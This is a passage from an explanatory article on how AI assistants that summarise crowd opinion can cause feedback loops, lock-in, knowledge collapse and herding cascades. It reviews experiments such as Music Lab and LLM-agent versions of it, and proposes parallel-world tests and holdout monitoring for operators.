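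This is an argument against using one set of weights for everything, but not necessarily against having one assistant. In the model, a single assistant that drew on residents for restaurants and visitors for hotels would do just as well as two separate ones, if people relied on it in the same way. Two assistants that both drew on every opinion in town would lose the advantage.

The model's estimate of the benefit is probably too high where ignorance is easy to spot, since someone who has never stayed at a hotel seldom reviews it. The model applies better where people hold firm opinions without first-hand experience, such as on whether a neighbourhood is safe at night.

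### Several language models instead of one

Each refresh of a chatbot's impression of public opinion comes from training a new model, and the training text may include output from older models. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can get worse, a problem known as *model collapse*.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having more models slows this down. They took 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divided the same total amount of Wikipedia text among them. After training, the models wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among the models for the next round. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

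A single model did best only when the experimenters counted at most the first two or three rounds, depending on the type of model. Over ten rounds, four models did best, or 16 when the experimenters used a larger model. A designer who compares one model with several in a short trial could therefore choose the arrangement that does worse later.

The models stayed useful to one another because each had trained on different text. Buying assistants from several companies may not provide the same variety, because commercial models make very similar errors. The experiment used models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and no people read the output or changed their minds.

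Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round reduced the damage, especially for the single model, but barely changed the best number of models. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) describes newer research in which even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. However, Hodel and West's human text came from the same fixed collection each time, so it repeated old facts and didn't add new ones, which a crowd report needs because restaurants change.

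### When fresh evidence keeps arriving

Slow refreshing looks good in the festival model largely because the model assumes that people receive private evidence only once, at the start. The first output averages opinions that nobody has influenced, and no new evidence arrives afterwards, so an AI with the right weights would do best if it hardly ever changed its answer.

When the truth changes, a slowly refreshed report takes longer to reflect it. Suppose a restaurant loses its chef and everyone who eats there notices. With ρ at 0.2, the report reflects 80% of the change in opinion after one refresh and 96% after two. With ρ at 0.9, it reflects 41% after five refreshes and 65% after ten. The report would take even longer to adjust if diners based their opinions partly on the old report.

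Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that even a steady supply of new evidence may never correct a mistake. In their model, every user makes a new, independent measurement of some quantity in every round, forever. Users also tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines the report with their own measurements.

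The trouble is that users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs from the round before. The AI makes the same mistake about what users tell it. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated certainty, where 1 means as much as its own, and let λ₂ be the weight each user gives to the AI's. With N − 1 users, the result depends on one number:

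(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by the weight users give to the assistant's reports and the weight the assistant gives to users' beliefs. If this product is 1 or less, everyone reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong estimate. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust is enough to cause *lock-in*, where a belief becomes dominant and almost impossible to dislodge.

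Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by this number. Users also keep adding new copies of a measurement to the loop, because they go on counting it in their private beliefs. At 0.9, the AI never gives a measurement more than ten times its initial weight. At 1.1, it gives a measurement about 1,300 times its initial weight after 50 round trips, and the newest measurements hardly matter. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each level. The simulations converged on the truth at 0.9, but all 15 settled on a false value at 1.1.

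"False" here means only that the group never reaches the exact answer. The early measurements of 100 people may average close to the truth. In that case, the error would be small, and the excessive certainty would do little harm until the truth changed, because the group would then barely respond.

A possible remedy is for the AI to average its users' certainty instead of adding it up, which gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1). The whole expression in the formula then equals λ₂, and lock-in can happen only if users trust the AI's certainty more than their own. Leaving influenced opinions out of the report would break the loop no matter how much users trusted the AI.

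### Simulated users and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the equations with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano each held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, they consulted an "authority" that they had been told was an expert but that only summarised their own opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one question, opinions began evenly divided and were tightly bunched at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

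Averaging alone would probably have left that group near the middle, so the language models' own behavior seems to have contributed to the shift. People might behave differently. The simulated users also received no new evidence about the question, so this test doesn't show whether evidence could have reversed the shift.

The researchers looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree to measure how far apart any two concepts were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

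If models learn from people and people learn from models, a new model version trained on more recent human text should make what users write less varied. The researchers therefore checked whether the trend in variety changed suddenly on the dates when the website switched to a new version. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden change suggests that the new version caused it.

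On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals and for time. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Over the whole year, moral, political and religious concepts became less varied among people using GPT-4 and more varied among people using GPT-3.5.

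These results are consistent with the feedback loop but don't establish it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways that might change what people type, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. All users switched at the same time, so there was no comparison group on the old version. Messages are also an imperfect record of belief, since someone who asks about fewer subjects hasn't necessarily changed their mind about any of them. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say that AI companies could run randomised experiments to settle the question. An assistant's operator could run one by delaying each update by some months for a random half of users.

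### Whether people go on producing evidence

Qiu and colleagues assume that people keep making measurements whatever the AI tells them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens if the AI makes people stop.

In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everybody can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. A diner needs to know what the town's restaurants are like and what they enjoy. Effort produces both kinds of knowledge at once. Someone who tries several restaurants learns their own tastes and can tell others which ones are good. They make all the effort, but other people get most of the benefit from the general knowledge.

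An AI that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to make the effort to learn first-hand. Each diner is better off today, but diners add fewer first-hand reports to the shared stock of knowledge. As the stock shrinks, the effort becomes less rewarding, because general knowledge makes personal experience useful. The result can be *knowledge collapse*, in which the shared stock eventually falls to zero while people still receive good personal advice. In this model, an AI that is too accurate can leave people worse off in the long run than a less accurate one.

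This happens only if the advice is accurate enough and people sharply cut their effort in response to it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that summaries of the theory often leave out the second condition. If professional duty, curiosity or an institution's rules keep people working, collapse is unlikely. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model divides people into identical cohorts that never overlap, which leaves out older people who could go on passing knowledge to the young. Later cohorts in the model do inherit the stock of general knowledge, but nobody keeps learning after everyone else has stopped. A few people who did might be enough to keep the stock from running out.

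The evidence on effort is uneven. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and less reading and writing on Wikipedia where ChatGPT was a good substitute. For crowd reports, the closest evidence is that AI summaries have had mixed effects on the number of reviews, which is another reason to track reviews per purchase.

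One remedy in the paper is to make the AI's advice deliberately less precise, so that people still have a reason to find things out. Users might reasonably object, and an outside auditor could struggle to tell this vagueness from vagueness that serves a commercial purpose. The other remedy, better pooling of what people have learned for themselves, avoids these problems, and in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. Reporting what diners found is closer to pooling, while saying "you should go to A" is closer to the personal advice that discourages effort, although most assistants do both.

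### How varied chatbot answers are

Press coverage in October 2026 brought the idea of knowledge collapse to a much wider audience. The research behind that coverage is more encouraging than the headline of *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026), which warned of a "vicious cycle".

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 language models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, grouped those that meant the same thing and measured how varied the claims were. The score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. A model that made 11 different claims about a topic would score only 1.7 if one claim made up 90% of the total and the other ten made up 1% each.

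Answers have become more varied over the past three years in most of the model families tested, but every model was still less varied than the top 40 pages of a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 on average, compared with 3,110 for the search pages, which makes it about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.

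These scores compare sources of information with each other, so they don't show that people know less than they used to, or that models are learning from people influenced by earlier models. The comparison with search is also slightly unfair to chatbots because few people read 40 pages, though the researchers' method probably understates how varied the search pages were. The scores also don't measure accuracy, so a model that invented a different false claim each time would score very well.

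Wright and colleagues found that models gave more varied answers when they looked up web pages first than when they worked from memory, which is a reason to choose a reporter that retrieves real reviews. The gain was larger for countries with more varied search results, and they warn that it could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate those pages. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, so paying for a bigger model is not a way to get a wider range of opinions.

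The models also reflected some people's knowledge more than others'. For five of the eight countries compared, answers in English matched the English Wikipedia's account of local people and events better than they matched the account in the local language. In the festival model, this would be like giving one group too much weight, and refreshing more slowly would preserve the mistake.

### Setting a refresh rule

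Fast refreshing does harm in these models because the AI takes in opinions that it has already influenced. A report avoids this feedback loop if it uses only answers from a holdout group or from people who answered before seeing the report. The operator can then refresh it as often as they like, but has to decide how far back the answers should go.

Suppose an assistant reports which of two restaurants most people think is better. It receives 100 independent answers a month, each right 70% of the time, and updates its report every day. If it used only that day's answers, it would have about three, and a majority of three is right 78% of the time. A majority of the latest 21 would be right 97% of the time, and if a change of chef made the other restaurant better, the report would switch to it in about three days on average. A majority of the latest 100 would almost never be wrong while conditions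 stayed the same, but the report would take about two weeks to switch.

How far back the answers should go depends on how quickly the subject changes. A guide to restaurants might use the last few weeks of answers, and a guide to hiking trails the last few years. An operator with no independent answers has to refresh the report slowly instead, and should first check whose opinions the early reports contain, because slow refreshing will keep those opinions in place.

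## Testing an assistant for cascades

Even with a careful refresh rule, an operator may not know whether the report is causing a cascade. Suppose that after a month, 930 of 1,000 diners have chosen restaurant A. The operator has data from only one town and one month, and can't tell from the tally alone whether A is better or the first few diners happened to go there and others followed.

To find out, the operator needs to know what would have happened with different early diners. If the month were run 20 times with a live count, each time with similar new diners whose signals were right 70% of the time, then in the basic model about 17 of the crowds would settle on the better restaurant and about three on the worse one. The operator would have to compare the crowds to see how much the result depended on luck.

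A *parallel worlds* experiment runs the same process in several separate groups to see whether they end up with different winners. Each group, or world, starts with an empty record, and its members see only the choices made in that world. Members of another group, the independent world, see nobody else's choices, so their choices show what people choose on their own.

### The Music Lab experiment

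Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used this design in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, had 14,341 participants, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers. Participants chose what to hear from a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands, rated each song they heard from one to five stars and could then download it for free.

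The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,200 people in each. The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors (about 1,400 people) to an independent world and a tenth (about 700) to each of eight influence worlds. In the influence worlds, visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top in the influence worlds and a random order in the independent world.

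In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight influence worlds than in the independent world. A song's share of downloads also varied more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. Songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly in the influence worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

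The evidence that showing counts changed the outcome is strong, because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not. The evidence about ranking is weaker, because the layout changed as well as the order. The two experiments also ran one after the other and recruited from different parts of the teenagers' site, so 36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second.

In a later analysis of the data, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found that the download counts affected which songs people chose to hear, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. An assistant that names three restaurants out of 300 limits what people consider much more than a download count does, so a test should record which options people looked at as well as which one they chose.

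### Planting a false winner

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, used the same kind of market, with 12,207 participants, to test whether false popularity becomes real. After a normal start, the site reversed the ranking in two worlds, so that the most popular song swapped places and counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered.

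Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the results in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and put more weight on the recovery. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap had given the higher count to the song that people liked less when choosing alone, and in all 20 the better-liked song gained ground afterwards. Among the second half of participants, the song that the swap had moved from first place to last was already getting more downloads than its replacement, 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

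Van de Rijt also split the downloads in each of the original 16 influence worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the ranking in the independent world. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the grid experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 that van de Rijt would expect if people had ignored the download counts. In the ranked-list experiment, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75. Van de Rijt describes the correction as nearly complete in both experiments, but that description fits the grid results better than the ranked-list results. In the one world where the later half matched less well, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in the other seven worlds in that experiment.

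The counts may have helped with the correction. Early visitors faced 48 unknown songs and missed many of the good ones, while later visitors could use the counts to find them.

Van de Rijt argues that a wrong option keeps its lead only if the next people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 95% of people so far have chosen A, although only 15% would choose it alone. If the next people choose A at a rate halfway between those figures, 55%, its overall share drops, later people see a smaller lead, and A eventually loses. In six earlier lines of experiment, van de Rijt found that people chose the popular option too rarely to sustain the lead they saw.

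This suggests a quick test that needs no parallel worlds. The tester shows volunteers a record in which the worse option leads and counts how many choose it. But the tester has to try leads of several sizes. In an earlier example, half of the people copied whichever option was ahead and the other half followed a signal that was right 70% of the time, so 65% chose the wrong option whenever it led. If the record showed 95% for the wrong option, these people would seem to be correcting the mistake, since 65% is less than 95%. But they would increase its lead if the record showed 55%. In either case, its share would settle at 65%.

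Van de Rijt recognised that the earlier experiments were too short to rule this out, and ran a longer one with seven choices between two options. In every trial, the "better" option, meaning only the one more people chose when they decided alone, eventually came out ahead.

The argument also assumes that people can easily find the less popular option and see that others chose it. In Music Lab, all 48 songs stayed on the page with their counts. A report that names only the most popular option leaves out the others and their counts, so the recovery of good songs is weak evidence that such a report would correct itself.

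### Four measures

*Distance from independent choices* shows how far a world has moved from what people choose alone. With two options, a tester can simply subtract one share from the other. With many options, researchers often use Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here pᵢ is option i's share in the influence world and rᵢ is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If people split 70 to 30 when they choose alone, an influence world that splits 95 to 5 has a divergence of 0.20, and one that splits 5 to 95 has a divergence of 0.96.

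*Unpredictability* is the difference in an option's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. Suppose the share choosing option A is 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 in four worlds. The six differences are 0.7, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.5. Option B gives the same result because its share in each world is 1 minus A's share.

Some difference between worlds is due to chance, so the tester also needs to compare random halves of the independent world. If opinion is evenly divided, halves of about 350 people typically differ by about 0.03, and halves of 20 people by about 0.13. The halves therefore have to be the same size as the influence worlds, which is why Salganik and colleagues made the independent world twice as large as the others.

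The *pull of early choices* is the correlation between options' shares among the first people in a world and their shares among everyone later. If it is higher than the correlation with the independent world, a few early users' choices predict the outcome better than what people like does. *Later correction* is van de Rijt's comparison of the two halves, which is positive if choices move closer to the independent ranking over time.

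A test that used only one of these measures could miss a serious problem, as these examples with two options show.

| Share choosing A in four worlds | Share choosing A alone | Average distance | Unpredictability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | Early choices decide the winner |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | The report pushes every world towards A |
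| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0 | People learn from one another, or the report exaggerates A's lead |

The second row matters especially for an AI reporter. If the same model writes the report in every world and always describes A too favourably, the worlds will agree, and only a comparison with the independent group will reveal the bias. None of the measures shows whether A is better, so the tester also needs questions with known answers, or a private survey of how satisfied people were with what they chose.

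### Music Lab with AI agents

A proper test needs hundreds or thousands of people, so a designer may want to use language models instead. For *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi and colleagues ran a version of Music Lab with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen worlds of 720 agents that showed counts. Eight of the sixteen listed the songs in random order, and the other eight ranked them by count.

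The 48 songs were new, and the agents saw only their titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Its recommendations went into the counts that the next agent saw.

When the worlds showed counts, the agents' choices diverged from their independent choices about nine times as much as people's had. When the worlds also ranked the songs, the agents' choices diverged about four times as much as people's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged much less than the others. With ranking, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to diverge less.

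The table shows how closely popularity in the influence worlds matched the choices of the first 30 participants and the choices in the independent world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only: match with the first 30 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Counts only: match with independent choices | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Ranked list: match with the first 30 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
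| Ranked list: match with independent choices | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Early choices probably influenced people more than the first column suggests. The first 30 visitors to a Music Lab world made only about 35 to 42 downloads in total, spread over 48 songs, so each song's share of those downloads was a noisy measure of its early popularity. By comparison, 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

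The reasoning models matched their independent choices at least as well as people did, yet their divergence was higher on average. Both can be true because divergence rises when a crowd makes its existing favourites far more dominant, even if the order of the songs hardly changes. Among the other models, the order changed too. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with a ranked list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity almost perfectly (0.998), while independent choices barely predicted it (0.12).

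Unlike people, the agents did not reliably correct themselves. With a ranked list, the average change between the earlier and later halves of the run was close to zero. Stronger models were less likely to herd, but they were not reliably better at recovering. A longer run might have produced a correction.

The multiples of nine and four are rough, because the two experiments differed in more than their participants. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a qualitative benchmark. People heard the songs and could stop after one, while agents read lyrics and had to choose four. People also tended to pick songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of the apparent human herding in the ranked list may therefore be reluctance to scroll. If so, the multiples understate how much more the models responded to popularity than people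 did.

Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four helped. Average divergence with a ranked list fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model, but unpredictability fell by only about a sixth. A restaurant assistant could similarly name more options, but its designer would have to test whether that works with people.

### AI traders that ignored the crowd

A financial trading experiment seems to show the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models in an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The models cascaded in 0 to 5% of their decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. The paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, is preliminary and was presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

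In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the current price and all earlier trades. Before learning their signal, traders state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing if it were good, and what they would do if it were bad. By the experiment's definition, a trader who would make the same trade either way is in a cascade.

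That definition includes people who trade against the crowd. In a 2026 version of the paper, Hansen and Lee break down the professionals' cascades in the market where these made up about 19% of decisions. They estimate that cascades following the crowd were about 5% of all decisions and cascades going against it were 9%, while the rest came when earlier trades were evenly balanced. The new version tested four AI models instead of three, and the share of AI decisions that were cascades rose to between 0 and 9%. All of the AI agents' cascades went against the crowd, so the difference in herding is about 5 percentage points, much smaller than the gap in the headline comparison.

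Prices partly explain the contrast with Music Lab. A popular song costs no more than an unpopular one, but each purchase of the asset raises its price. In the market just described, the price already reflects everything earlier trades reveal, so traders do best by following their own signals.

Prices can't be the whole explanation. Hansen and Lee also tested a market with a fixed price, which is the basic cascade model. In that model, a lead of two among earlier choices should outweigh anyone's own signal. The agents still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although copying would have been better in about a third of them.

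The agents' written reasons suggest that they mostly ignored other people's trades when valuing the asset. In one round of a market where prices adjusted slowly, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal. The same mistake explains the trades against the crowd. After a run of sales pushed the price below 16, some agents bought even with a bad signal because they still valued the asset at 30.

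A model given a probability and a price has an obvious way to calculate an answer without considering the crowd, but a model asked to choose four songs from a list of titles has few clues besides the counts. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the instructions. In Hansen and Lee's slowly adjusting market, telling the agents when herding was the most profitable choice raised it from none to 47% of decisions. Using red for good news and green for bad cut the share of decisions that followed the signals from about 98% to 51%.

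### Whether simulated users can replace people

Language models cannot replace people in a cascade test. They herded more than people when choosing songs and less when trading, so a tester would not know whether a simulation overestimated or underestimated the danger. Giving the models human personas doesn't solve the problem. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act like a typical human, driven partly by greed and fear, and those agents still never herded.

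Simulated users also vary less than people from the start. Even in the independent worlds of the song experiment, the agents' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads had been. A test that simulates a town using copies of one model therefore leaves out some of the disagreement that could break a cascade.

Rehearsing the test in simulation can show whether counts leak from one world to another, whether the log records every report and whether influenced choices get into a count that should exclude them. Simple programs that copy the leader a fixed fraction of the time may be more useful for this than language models, because the tester can raise that fraction and see when a wrong leader's lead stops shrinking. A design that fails at a modest level of copying needs fixing before anyone recruits volunteers, and even one that passes needs testing with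 people.

AI agents that book restaurants for their owners are real users of the report. An operator who serves them should test both the agents and people, using the same models and instructions the agents will have in practice.

### Before release

The main test should compare groups that see no report, groups that see a plain count and groups that see the assistant's report. The difference between the last two shows what the assistant's wording and AI label add to ordinary social influence. The test would also fill the gap described earlier by measuring how people respond when an AI reports only others' choices.

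Each group that sees a report needs its own parallel worlds, and enough of them that a wrong cascade is likely to show up. If the basic model is right and each cascade is correct 84.5% of the time, a tester who runs eight worlds has a 26% chance of seeing all of them settle on the better restaurant, which would make the report look safe. With 20 worlds, the chance is about 3%.

When there are only two options, the worlds can be small, because a textbook cascade nearly always starts within ten people. For each kind of report, 800 volunteers could be split into 20 worlds of 40. Another 200 could choose alone, as a comparison group for both kinds of report. If 70% of those 200 choose the better restaurant, the share choosing it will differ by about 0.08 on average between random groups of 40 drawn from them. If a report caused textbook cascades, the unpredictability would be about 0.25.

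Small worlds end too soon to show whether people later correct a mistake, so the tester should also run a few with several hundred people each. To test recovery, the tester can start a world with the real opinions of ten people who prefer the less popular restaurant. The report then describes real but unrepresentative choices, and the tester can see how long later volunteers take to overcome them. Afterwards, the tester should tell the volunteers how those early opinions were chosen.

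Asking each volunteer several questions gives more outcomes for the same recruiting cost. Some questions should have answers the tester already knows, such as the attendance at a past festival, so that the tester can distinguish a helpful consensus from a mistaken one. For questions of taste, the tester can have volunteers try what they chose and rate it privately.

The tester also has to keep the worlds separate, because people who share information between them will make the results look more alike. The Music Lab team let people take part even when they might have learned what others had chosen, because blocking them would have given them a reason to lie. The team marked their data and left it out of the analysis. Salganik's *musiclab* links to the experiment's anonymised data, which a tester can use to check the calculations before collecting new data.

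### After release

A test with volunteers can't fully reproduce real use, so the operator should keep a permanent random holdout group, whose opinions stay independent of the report. The group has to be permanent because a new model, new wording or a new kind of user can change how strongly people follow the report.

The log should show which report each user saw, which group the assistant assigned them to, which options they looked at, what they chose and how satisfied they were. The operator should compare users by assigned group, including those who were offered the report but never opened it. People who open a report may be less sure of what they want, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of the report with differences between the people.

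The operator should look at the results for each question, because the overall average can hide wrong herds. If the assistant covers 100 pairs of restaurants and its live counts settle on the worse restaurant in 15 of them, almost all its users choose the worse restaurant in those 15, while most of the holdout group choose the better one.

The operator should set the warning thresholds before seeing any results and give them to an auditor, or it will be tempted to explain each bad result away. These are examples for a service with 100 people a month in the holdout group for each question.

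| Warning sign | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The holdout group prefers a different option from the one the report puts ahead | At least 60 of 100 people, two months in a row | Base the report on the holdout group's choices |
| Users are less satisfied than the holdout group on a particular question | A gap that chance would produce less than once in 100 comparisons, two months in a row | Withdraw that report and check it against the original opinions |
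| Early users' choices predict later ones better than the holdout group's do | Any three-month period, comparing equal numbers of people across many questions | Collect more independent answers before showing a report |
| Users' choices move further from the holdout group's | Two three-month periods in a row | Check whether the report is counting influenced choices |
| Users stop choosing an option that the holdout group still chooses | None of the last 200 users, but at least 10 of 100 in the holdout group | Name the option in the report and give people's reasons for choosing it |

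Requiring the same result two months in a row prevents most false alarms. If people are evenly divided, there is about a 3% chance that at least 60 in a holdout group of 100 will favour the option reported as less popular. A service that covers 1,000 such questions would have about 28 false alarms a month without the two-month rule and about one with it. If 70% of people actually prefer the supposedly less popular option, the rule still detects the problem about 97% of the time, but if only 60% do, it detects it less than a third of the time. The operator can catch more of these closer cases by pooling several months of holdout answers, provided the restaurants haven't changed in the meantime.

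After release, an operator can also run parallel worlds by dividing users at random into a few groups and showing each group a report based only on its own members' choices. If the groups settle on different restaurants, early choices are probably deciding the winner. Agreement between the groups is harder to interpret, because diners in all of them see the same queues and read the same reviews elsewhere.
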